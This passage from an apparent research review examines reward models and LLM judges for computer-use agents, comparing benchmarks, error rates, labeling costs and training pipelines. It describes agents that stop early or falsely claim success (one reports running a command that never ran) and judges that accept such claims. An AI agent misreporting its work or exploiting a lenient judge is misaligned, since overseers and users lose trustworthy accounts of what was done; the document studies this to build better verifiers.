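Without the Selector, the system checks more steps but accepts more failures. Li and colleagues call this evidence dilution, meaning that dozens of correct but unimportant clicks outweigh the one mistake that decided the outcome. This resembles the padding result, but here the distraction comes from both the check results and the images.

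In the last row, a rule that every milestone must pass rejects 95% of the successful runs, because agents often click the wrong thing and recover. The Judge therefore has to decide which failed milestones still matter at the end.

Adding the Reviewer mainly makes the system stricter. Precision rises by about seven points and recall falls by about six, while accuracy improves by only about one. Li and colleagues also tried a milder Reviewer, which offered suggestions instead of looking for flaws and reached 88.7% precision and 86.4% recall. They chose the strict version because they consider false successes especially harmful in training.

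Checking milestones locally works well when the evidence lies in a single transition, such as a photo appearing after a tap on the shutter. It works less well for the speaker-notes failure. The screenshots before and after the typing show notes appearing under a slide, as they should, but the correct wording is in a document the agent opened many steps earlier. The Selector would have to copy that wording into the milestone, or the Judge would have to compare the notes with that document.

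### A text timeline and questions about single images

SeekJudge separates finding the right screenshot from reading the detail in it, two jobs that other judges often do at once. Wan and colleagues divide the work among four agents, all running on one 9B model.

The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each step and describes the change in a few lines. The Ground agent looks at the screenshot before the action and identifies what the computer-use agent clicked, so that "click 128, 453" becomes the name of a button or field. Together they turn the trajectory into a text timeline with two entries per step.

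The Seek agent reads the timeline. If the timeline is enough to reach a verdict, the agent gives one. Otherwise, it picks a screenshot and writes a specific question about it. The Analyze agent receives only that question and that image, and returns a text answer to the Seek agent. The loop can run for up to eight rounds, and one round may contain several questions. No agent sees more than two images at a time.

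In the speaker-notes run, the timeline would show that the agent opened notes.docx and later typed text under slides 8 to 12. The Seek agent could query the early screenshot of the document for the remarks on slide 8, then query a later screenshot for the contents of the notes field. It would compare the two answers as text, so it doesn't matter how far apart the screenshots are.

It depends on good questions, however. If the Seek agent asks only what the notes are about, both answers might be "the budget", and the mistake would go unnoticed. The Condense agent has a similar weakness, since it summarizes each step before anyone knows which details will matter. If it leaves out the visit to notes.docx, the Seek agent may never look there.

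The Seek agent classifies every step and rates the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, including the share of the goal completed, the reliability of the evidence for success and the reliability of the evidence for failure. Rating the two kinds of evidence separately distinguishes a run that clearly failed from one whose screenshots are inconclusive.

A small decision-tree model then combines the seven ratings into one score, constrained so that a better rating on any dimension never lowers the score. A score above a fixed threshold counts as success. For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues drop the two ratings that describe the goal itself (feasibility and clarity). GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so these ratings cannot help rank them.

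Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of the system contributes by removing parts in turn, using two large models in place of their own. The complete system reached an F1 of 74.9. Removing the question loop lowered it to 72.6, and removing the Condense agent as well lowered it to 67.1. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the written summaries, with a smaller gain from looking again at particular images.

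The timeline also keeps the input short. For a trajectory with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. The timeline also saves training time, because the Condense and Ground agents can process a step while the environment carries out later actions. This reduced the overhead, mostly time spent waiting for the reward model, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

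### Watching the whole run as video

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExeVRM, a model that receives the instruction and a video with one frame per step, taken after the action. The method keeps every step but removes the parts of the images that carry little information. ExeVRM does not receive the agent's thoughts or actions, so it can judge agents that record their work in different formats, and a false claim of success in the agent's reasoning cannot influence it.

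A vision encoder divides each frame into a grid of patches and turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers describing that part of the image. Song and colleagues then apply two filters and keep only the tokens that pass both.

The spatial filter removes large uniform areas, such as an empty desktop background. It links neighboring patches if the distance between their tokens is below a threshold, which groups similar patches into connected regions. It then deletes every region above a certain size and keeps the small ones, which are more likely to contain text or buttons.

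To remove repetition, the temporal filter keeps the first frame's token at each grid position as a reference and drops later tokens that are nearly identical to it. When a token differs enough, the filter keeps it and makes it the new reference. For example, if a menu covers a patch of toolbar only in the thirteenth frame of a 31-frame video, the filter keeps three of the patch's 31 tokens: the first frame's, the thirteenth's, when the menu appears, and the fourteenth's, when the toolbar returns. Because the filter compares each token with the last one kept, not with the previous frame's, it also detects a slow change once the change has grown large enough.

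Pruning makes it practical to train on long videos at a resolution where small text is legible. But the spatial filter might delete uniform patches that show whether the agent succeeded, such as an empty notes field or a slide background that the user wanted in blue. The remaining tokens may still contain some information about the deleted patches.

Leaving out the agent's text can also lose information, since typed words may scroll out of view between frames. Sun and colleagues' judges lost 7.2 points without the text, but those judges normally use it, whereas Song and colleagues trained ExeVRM to work without it. On Song and colleagues' benchmark, the 8B version of ExeVRM reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

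Song and colleagues also found that the dense video worked better than a few scattered screenshots. That seems to conflict with the padding test, in which a judge did worse when given more of the run. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since both judges use 8B models from the Qwen3-VL family. CUAJudge used a general model with no training as a judge, while ExeVRM was trained on thousands of complete runs with the redundant patches removed. Extra screenshots may therefore be a problem mainly for models that have not learned what to ignore.

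## How often are reward models wrong, and in which direction?

To measure a reward model's errors, researchers collect trajectories, have people decide which ones succeeded, and compare the model's judgments with theirs. The best reward models now agree with people on about nine trajectories in ten. Most reward models are more likely to accept a failure than to reject a success. Some show the opposite bias, and the same model can show either one depending on its instructions.

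### Early tests on web and desktop tasks

AgentRewardBench (2025) contains 1,302 expert-labeled trajectories from four agent models on five web benchmarks. Its main result, as Rosset and colleagues summarize it, is that no judge exceeded 70% precision. This means that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

For desktop tasks, Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, labeled 272 OSWorld trajectories by hand, 139 successes and 133 failures. The team kept only runs of fewer than 25 steps and left out tasks that no agent could do or that almost every agent could. It then tested seven open models with two prompts. One prompt, from ZeroGUI, asks only whether the run succeeded. The other, from a system called SE-WSM, also asks for redundant steps, the first error and a better action. The strongest model, GLM-4.5V-106B, gave these results:

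| Prompt | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 92.8% | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| SE-WSM | 77.0% | 83.5% | 80.1% |

Asking the model to look for faults barely changed the number of errors, but it turned a lenient judge into a slightly strict one.

The team used this difference to build an ensemble of three judges: GLM with each prompt, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter one. The ensemble abstains unless all three agree. Its precision is 89.8%, and 93.3% of the runs it rejects really failed. These figures imply that it decides 178 of the 272 runs, gets 163 of them right, and abstains on 94. A majority vote among the same three judges decides every run but is right on only 83.1%, about one point better than GLM alone.

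Abstaining suits rejection sampling, where a developer can discard doubtful runs and collect more. But it could also remove the most instructive attempts. The Youtu-Agent Team did not test the ensemble in reinforcement learning.

The team also examined 53 of GLM's errors. In 19, the model reasoned badly from evidence it had read correctly, and in 16 it misread a screenshot. For example, it missed that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough. Only one error occurred because the screenshots lacked the necessary evidence, which was the file size of a compressed image. For short desktop runs like these, most mistakes seem to come from how the model reads and reasons rather than from the limits of screenshots.

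### OSReward: 27 judges on four platforms

OSReward, by Sun and colleagues, is the broadest of these tests. Its 1,019 trajectories (440 successes and 579 failures) come from live websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and some are 100 steps long. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families produced them on tasks that people wrote or vetted, and people labeled every trajectory. Some tasks have outcomes that no checker could test.

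Each judge receives the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's thoughts and actions from every step, then labels the run a success or failure. The prompt warns that the agent may have falsely claimed success. Under its strict rules, a run fails if a login wall or similar obstacle permanently blocks it, even if the agent behaved sensibly. A correct answer also counts as a failure if the agent supplied it from memory without confirming it on screen.

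The hard set, OSReward-Hard, contains 284 of these trajectories, drawn mostly from those on which the human annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers checked each one again. About 70% of them are failures, many of which read like completed tasks. The table gives results for six of the 27 judges, along with a constant answer of "fail" for comparison:

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Hard set: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
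|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
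| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 leads on both sets, but on the hard set a program that answers "fail" every time would tie with it. Accuracy rewards a judge for guessing the more common answer, so Sun and colleagues also report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (success recall + failure recall) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on successes and recall on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of the two. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.7%, so it can tell successes from failures, though far from perfectly. Balanced accuracy also changes the ranking on the hard set, where GPT-5.2 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about four points on accuracy but has a balanced accuracy of 53.8%, compared with Sonnet's 68.1%. GPT-5.2 scores well on accuracy mainly because it rejects most runs and most runs in that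 set are failures.

The selection of the hard set favored runs that confused people, so its scores are not the error rates to expect in training. The scores do show that judges have the most trouble with failures that look like successes. Claude Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

### How strong is the leniency?

According to Sun and colleagues, false acceptances outnumber false rejections by three to one across the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. This is partly because the test set contains more failures than successes, which gives judges more chances to accept wrongly. But error rates within each class, which correct for this imbalance, still show a clear bias. On average, the 27 judges accepted about 23% of the failures and rejected about 7% of the successes. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates are much closer, at 11% and 9%.

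In two thirds of all the errors, the agent stops before finishing and the judge accepts the run anyway. In one example, an agent reported running `git status`, but the command never appeared in the terminal. In another, a spreadsheet formula looked plausible and the file was saved, but the formula returned zero from nonzero source data.

Of the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested, 23 leaned toward accepting unfinished tasks. The other four (GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) had higher failure recall than success recall. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted about 45 failures, which contradicts the paper's claim that accepting unfinished tasks is every judge's leading error.

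The judges also overrated the quality of successful runs. People had rated these runs for efficiency and alignment (whether the agent kept to what the user wanted without side effects). The best judge scored 63.5% on a balanced measure where a constant rating scores 50%. The main weakness was alignment, where judges tended to give the top rating almost regardless of the run.

Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers to see whether the bias extends beyond their own labels. In 88% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the checker rejected. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, where the last five screenshots cover less of the work. This comparison is weaker evidence of leniency than the human-labeled results, because OSWorld's checkers sometimes reject good work, which makes a judge that correctly accepts it look lenient.

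### Do judges believe what the agent says?

Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' leniency to the agent's written account. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of their verdicts. The drop in accuracy was several times as large on the web, where the words an agent typed may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first one and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. A judge that relies this heavily on text could easily give a passing verdict to an agent that wrongly reports success.

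The ablation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Most of the useful text is therefore the list of actions, which records what the agent tried to do. A more direct test would delete only the claim of success and count how many failures the judge still accepts.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) comes closer to that test, although its agents call software tools and don't operate a screen. It uses AUROC to measure how well judges separate false successes from true ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success, and chance is 0.5. Across five judge models with various prompts, the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed,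 so even without the agent's claim of success the judge still separated them poorly. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help.

The same experiments do show that agents' claims influence judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges' failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended by claiming success than for runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of what had happened. But judges also missed false successes on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write no closing message and signal completion through a database entry. A confident ending seems to be one of several signs of completion that can mislead a judge.

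Screenshots mattered more in a test on phones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built MobileJudgeBench from 931 human-labeled trajectories across 59 apps and tested 30 judges, combining six procedures with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. For a simple judge that reads the actions and some screenshots, increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. Adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini but produced no gain with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

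The two results on screenshots are compatible because the experiments selected screenshots differently. Sun and colleagues varied how many screenshots the judge received from the end of the run, where neighboring screens often look much the same. Wang and colleagues spread their 48 screenshots over the whole run, so the judge could also see work that was no longer visible at the end. In both experiments, the agent's reasoning added little once the judge had the agent's actions.

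### Asking again, thinking longer and voting

When a judge runs again on the same input, 6% to 9% of its verdicts change, but its overall accuracy stays about the same because it makes about as many new errors as it corrects. A benchmark score can therefore be stable even though the individual labels used in training are not. If verdicts changed independently, 39% to 53% of GRPO groups of eight would have at least one change on a second run. Screenshot changes that look harmless on average alter 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the judge on the same input does.

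Longer reasoning helps weak judges most. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4. GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. Reasoning helps more in some text-only judging. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that it raised GPT-5.6 from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct one of two written answers. One possible reason is that more reasoning can't make up for evidence that a judge misread or never received.

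On OSReward, majority voting among the top three judges gains only about one point. If judges made errors independently, three that were each right 89% of the time would reach about 97% by majority vote. Pairs of top judges agree with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, and judges from different companies agree almost as often as judges from the same one.

For 99% of the trajectories, at least one judge in OSReward's pool gave the right verdict. This is weak evidence that a better way of combining the verdicts exists, because a pool with one judge that accepted everything and another that rejected everything would reach 100%. OSReward's pool includes models that accept almost everything and at least one that is fairly strict.

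Voting is more useful for trading false acceptances against false rejections. On MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues ran all six procedures with GPT-5-mini. Accepting a run when at least three procedures voted for it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%, which means it rejected about a third of the successful runs.

### The Universal Verifier's strict verdicts

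The Universal Verifier, a rubric-based system from Rosset and colleagues, is also more likely to reject a success than to accept a failure. They tested it on CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of web trajectories by the small agent model Fara-7B: 140 labeled by the researchers' own annotators and 106 labeled by annotators from the company Browserbase. In the first set, the verifier accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. In the second, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. It agreed with human annotators about as much as two annotators agreed with each other.

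These rates come from small samples. The first set seems to contain about 59 failures, so a rate of 1% means at most about one wrong acceptance per pass. The expert who designed the verifier also used this set during development, so the 8% is a better guide to its performance on new runs.

The second set apparently contains only about 17 successes, and their labels are uncertain. Annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output, then saw its verdict and reasons and could revise their labels. The 31% figure uses the revised labels. In the pass shown to annotators, the verifier had rejected 62% of the runs first labeled as successes and 35% of those labeled as successes after revision. Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure.

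Some of those changes were clear corrections. One agent, asked to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, set the right filters but passed over a cheaper listing visible in the results. Other annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier, so the true rate of wrongful rejection could lie anywhere between the two figures.

Even a false-positive rate of 8% can leave many failures among the accepted runs when most runs fail. The second set had about 89 failures and 17 successes. The verifier accepted roughly seven of the failures and twelve of the successes, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed. The same would happen in training on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

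### Model, procedure and tasks

An error rate of 1% or 8% looks far better than the 23% average on OSReward, but the two tests share no trajectories. Sun and colleagues left specialized reward systems out of their comparison because such systems need their own input formats. The choice of model still explains a good deal. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier and the older WebVoyager evaluator with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and both models also appear in OSReward:

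| Procedure and test set | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, OSReward | GPT-4o | 31% | 3% |
| Plain prompt, OSReward | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, first CUAVerifierBench set | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, first CUAVerifierBench set | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| Universal Verifier, first CUAVerifierBench set | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% |
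| Universal Verifier, first CUAVerifierBench set | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, while the 1% and 32% above are averages over three runs. With every procedure, changing from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 turned a lenient judge into a strict one. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt has almost the same error rates on OSReward as the full Universal Verifier has on the second CUAVerifierBench set (8% and 31%). Much of the verifier's strictness therefore seems to come from its underlying model.

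The verifier's design also affects its error rates. With GPT-5.2 on the first set, it rejected far fewer successes and accepted fewer failures than the WebVoyager evaluator. On the second set, it accepted 8% of failures, compared with 28% for the WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-5.2, but it rejected more successes. Rosset and colleagues are right that a better model alone doesn't reproduce their results, but their system with GPT-4o accepts more than a third of failures. With GPT-5, it accepts 5% of failures and rejects 21% of successes, a more even balance.

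The judging procedure can also change whether a model errs mainly by accepting failures or by rejecting successes. On OSReward, Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 99% of successes and 45% of failures. When Li and colleagues gave the same model the last two screenshots under ZeroGUI's procedure, it accepted 71% of successes and about 12% of failures. GPT-5-mini, a reasonable judge on OSReward, accepted 2.9% of successes under that procedure. The two tests use different trajectories and labels, but differences this large suggest that a judge's leniency depends partly on what it is given and how the prompt defines success.

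MobileJudgeBench supports the same view. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five existing judging procedures got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the last screen when the evidence appeared earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges accepted. Typical causes were partial completion and missed conditions, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. Neither model was systematically lenient toward agents from its own family, and Qwen was harsher on failed runs by a Qwen agent than on those by other agents.

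The effect of the task mix is harder to isolate. Phone runs are often short, and on OSReward's hard set judges did best on mobile and worst on Windows. Judges had more trouble catching failures that depend on reading the screen than failures of planning, which they can often detect from the text. CUAVerifierBench contains only web runs by one small agent, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of the stronger agents in OSReward, so the low false-positive rates measured on CUAVerifierBench may not carry over to long desktop tasks.

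## Who labels the examples that a reward model learns from?

Most general models accept too many failed attempts when developers use them as judges. Training a model to judge can reduce this bias, but it requires tens of thousands of trajectories, each with a verdict and preferably a written reason. People label the trajectories that researchers use to test reward models, but labeling a training set by hand would take too long. Other AI models therefore supply most of the training labels, and the trained model can inherit their mistakes.

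### What a careful label costs

Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labeling the 1,019 trajectories of OSReward, or about 47 minutes on each. At that rate, 100,000 trajectories would take about 78,500 hours, which is 39 years of full-time work for one person.

Six computer science graduate students labeled the trajectories after trying out the applications. For each trajectory, three of them independently reviewed every screenshot, thought and action, chose a verdict and wrote down their reasons. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the trajectory together and decided. The 800 hours also cover a further review of the hard cases, but not the work of writing roughly 1,500 tasks and screening out nearly half of them.

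A developer could have each trajectory labeled only once, though nobody would then catch the labeler's mistakes. The students labeled 1,128 trajectories three times each, including some that the reviewers later discarded, so one reading took at most 14 minutes on average. At that rate, labeling 100,000 trajectories once each would still take just under 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of work for one person.

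Labeling costs more when annotators write reasons for their verdicts, but a verdict alone doesn't show which of 50 screenshots it was based on. Reviewers need the reasons to settle disagreements. Training a reward model to give an explanation before its verdict also requires examples of explanations.

### How often people agree

All three students agreed on 75% of the OSReward trajectories, and any two of them agreed on 83.3%. The reviewers discarded 109 trajectories with quality problems instead of forcing a label. They later re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set and found that 18 had wrong labels.

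Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both call most runs failures will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "success" and "failure" verdicts but assigned them at random.

For CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues compared pairs of Browserbase annotators on 103 web tasks. Before seeing the Universal Verifier's output, the annotators agreed on 79.6% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.57. These figures imply that they called about 61% of the runs failures and would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Their actual agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

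After the annotators read the verifier's verdicts and reasons, raw agreement rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53. The annotators had changed many labels from success to failure, and now labeled about 75% of runs as failures. This raised chance agreement to about 63%, so the higher raw agreement was a slightly smaller improvement on chance.

People agree even less about how well an agent worked, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.45 for process labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' rubric scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so they often fell on opposite sides of the 0.8 cutoff for success.

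Experts also dispute labels that other people have already checked. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 agent runs with human verdicts on each run as a whole and on every step. One annotator checked each label twice. OpenAI's Codex then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators corrected 12 of them and discarded 7 cases they could not settle. An expert who had taken no part in the labeling judged all 278 runs without seeing the labels and matched 80.9% of them. Wan and colleagues had deliberately kept runs that their own models were unsure about, so people would probably agree more on ordinary runs.

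Some disagreements come from different standards. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labeled successful, and counted eight as failures. But at least one of the eight looks like an oversight by the original annotators. The task asked for the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

### Correction or influence?

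The Browserbase annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments after reading the verifier's reasons. The labels improved where annotators corrected oversights, but got worse where they merely deferred to the verifier, which also makes the verifier look more accurate than it is.

One annotator's account suggests that the annotator was correcting earlier mistakes. In one run, the agent found the names of a set of Brooklyn neighborhood maps but never gave them to the user. In another, it listed services at a UPS location, though no screenshot showed those services. The annotator had accepted them because they sounded normal for UPS. Anyone can check both faults against the trajectory.

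Other evidence suggests that the verifier influenced the annotators. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved toward the verifier's verdict. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators' combined labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63, while kappa between the annotators themselves fell by 0.04. If the reasons had only helped the annotators see what happened, the annotators should also have agreed more with one another, though such a small fall on 103 tasks could easily be chance.

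The choice of labels affects the main claim about the Universal Verifier, that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Its kappa of 0.58 on the Browserbase runs measures agreement with the revised labels. Against the original labels, its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Some annotators would recheck their labels without seeing a verdict, which would show how many mistakes people catch just by rereading. Others would read a deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasons, which would show how easily they accept it. Without such a test, the original labels are the safer basis for measuring the verifier, even though they probably contain more missed failures. The revision was also one-sided because the verifier is strict. Annotators changed a failure to a success only twice after reading its verdicts,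 so successes they had wrongly marked as failures probably kept the wrong label.

### Keeping the runs on which judges agree

To train their own reward model, OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues replaced human annotators with a panel of models. They built the training set, OS-Shepherd-100K, as follows:

1. Agents from several model families attempt tasks on the web, Windows and Ubuntu. Public datasets supply more trajectories, including all those from macOS and phones.
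2. Strong general models judge the trajectories. The judges and the choice of screenshots vary, and the process produces 321,631 verdicts.
3. A filter keeps a trajectory only if the verdicts are nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissents. About 85% of the trajectories pass.
4. The shared verdict becomes the label, and the dataset stores one judge's written reasoning with it. This is normally Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If Gemini did not judge the run, or disagreed with the label, the dataset uses the reasoning of a judge that agreed.

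Sun and colleagues mostly use a single judge's reasoning because freely mixing reasoning styles made early training unstable. They end up with about 96,600 examples from 70,000 trajectories. Some trajectories appear twice, once with only a verdict to learn and once with a verdict and ratings of the agent's efficiency and alignment. People would have needed about 55,000 hours to label 70,000 trajectories to OSReward's standard.

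In the first of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning teaches Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the stored reasoning and verdicts. This makes the model much less lenient, but it still marks many failed attempts as successful.

Sun and colleagues then apply GRPO to the judge, so each "attempt" is a judgment of a trajectory. They select about 3,100 trajectories, mostly false successes that the fine-tuned model gets wrong with its most probable answer but sometimes gets right when it samples. A group of eight judgments of one of these trajectories is likely to contain both right and wrong verdicts, and GRPO can't learn without both. A verdict in the required format earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong, and any other output earns 0.

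"Correct" here means matching the panel's label. A judgment that matches gets a reward of 1 even if its explanation cites a mistake the agent didn't make. The filter has the same limitation, because judges can agree that a run failed but give incompatible reasons.

The table compares both sizes of OS-Shepherd with the models they started from, using OSReward's human labels:

| Model | Full set: success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy | Hard set: success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
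|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

On the hard set, the 9B model went from catching one failure in seven to catching more than half, but it also went from accepting nearly every success to rejecting a third of them. Its balanced accuracy rose by only six points, so the model mostly became stricter and improved less at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues say much the same of the GRPO stage, which they found changed where the model errs but not how often.

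Greater strictness can still be useful, because rewarding a failed attempt as a success trains the agent to repeat it. Judging all of OSReward with the model also costs only $1.36, compared with about $45 with GPT-5.5. The larger version performs almost the same as the smaller one, which suggests that the training data now limits the results more than model size does.

Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd-9B on CUAStepBench. It accepted 63.4% of the successful runs, and 74.2% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. For their own SeekJudge-9B, the corresponding figures were 80.8% and 68.6%. OS-Shepherd therefore remains strict, and still rejects many successful runs, when the trajectories and labels come from another team.

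### What an agreement filter leaves in and takes out

A filter based on agreement removes only the errors on which judges differ. The best models on the OSReward benchmark are wrong on about 11% of runs. If two such judges made independent errors, both would be wrong on roughly 1.2% of runs (0.11²), and those errors would pass the filter.

Top judges agree with a kappa of about 0.71, which implies that two of them give the same verdict on about 86% of runs. On the other 14%, exactly one of them must be wrong, so each judge is wrong alone on about 7%. Both are wrong on another 4%. A filter that required these two judges to agree would keep all of these shared errors, and nearly 5% of its labels would be wrong, compared with 1.5% if the judges erred independently.

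Adding more judges and varying the screenshots should lower that error rate, but by less than you would expect from the number of judges. Since most judges are lenient, the remaining errors are probably mostly failed runs labeled "success". Training on them would teach the new model the same leniency that its developers want to remove.

OS-Shepherd did not learn to be very lenient overall from its training labels, since it rejects 86% of failures on the full human-labeled set. On the hard set, it rejects 57.6% of failures, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Lenient labels may not explain that gap, because a 9B model might do worse than Opus even with perfect labels. Human labels for a random sample of the training set would settle whether the original labels are too lenient. Labeling 300 trajectories to OSReward's standard would take about 235 hours, a small expense compared with the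 cost of building the set.

The filter also discards the cases a judge might learn most from. The training set leaves out runs on which the model judges disagreed, even though OSReward's hard set came mostly from runs on which the human annotators disagreed. The GRPO stage concentrates on difficult cases, but these are difficult only for a 9B model, since its teachers had already agreed on all of them.

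Sun and colleagues suggest training on the judges' degree of confidence as a possible remedy, but they have not yet tried it. A run that splits the panel could then stay in the data with a label near 0.5.

### From 20 labeled runs to 11,000

Wan and colleagues need even fewer human labels to produce SeekJudge's training data. A person labels about 20 "seed" trajectories, which serve to tune the instructions of the models that label everything else:

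1. The person gives each seed SeekJudge's seven ratings and assigns every step to one of nine classes, such as a completed sub-goal, a wrong action or a false claim of completion.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight language model, labels the same seeds. Claude Code studies the cases it gets wrong and revises the prompt that defines the ratings and classes.
3. Codex writes descriptions of the agent's progress in about 1,000 trajectories. Claude Code uses them to tune another prompt, which governs what the judge asks about the screenshots and when it stops asking.
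4. With both prompts fixed, DeepSeek-V3.2 judges 11,094 trajectories, while Gemini 3.0 Flash reads the images for it. The system records everything that each of SeekJudge's four agents receives and writes.
5. These records become 45,416 training examples for a single 9B model, which learns all four roles.

Besides the verdict and its explanation, the records include the judge's questions about particular screenshots and the answers it received, so the 9B model also learns how to look for evidence.

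The 20 human-labeled seeds shape a prompt, but models supply all 11,000 training labels. If no seed covers a disputed case, such as whether an agent may use a different website from the one the user named, DeepSeek's own interpretation determines the label, and the 9B model learns it as if it were the human standard.

SeekJudge also uses more than 20 labels in total. Wan and colleagues fitted the model that combines the seven ratings into one score using labels from the three benchmarks on which they report results. For reinforcement learning, they fitted another version to about 1,000 attempts labeled by checkers. To test whether using the benchmark labels had inflated their results, they refitted the benchmark version so that it never scored a trajectory whose label it had seen. F1 changed by less than two points on every benchmark and rose on one. The extra labels therefore don't seem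 to distort the results, but a team that copied the method would need some labels of its own.

On AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B reached 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. The same four-agent procedure with an untrained 8B model had 46.3% precision and 90.1% recall. The two versions use different base models, so training may not explain the whole difference. But as with OS-Shepherd, the trained judge accepts fewer failures and rejects more successes. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge-9B scored an F1 of 74.2, almost the same as the 74.9 of two much larger models running the same procedure. Distillation has transferred most of what such models can do, so their mistakes are likely to persist too.

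### Making failures by changing the instruction

Reward models need examples of failed runs, but public datasets contain mostly successful ones because developers collected them to teach agents what to do. Song and colleagues created failed examples for ExeVR-53k, the training set of the video-based model ExeVRM, by keeping the recording of a run and changing its instruction.

Suppose a recording shows someone sorting a table by date, oldest first. GPT-5.2 takes the recording and writes an instruction that would make sense on the same screen but that the person did not carry out, perhaps "sort the table by date, newest first". The recording and the new instruction together form an example of failure. GPT-5.2 also writes a short explanation of the mismatch and names the step where it first becomes visible. Song and colleagues checked these pairs by hand, and every pair in a selected subset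 passed.

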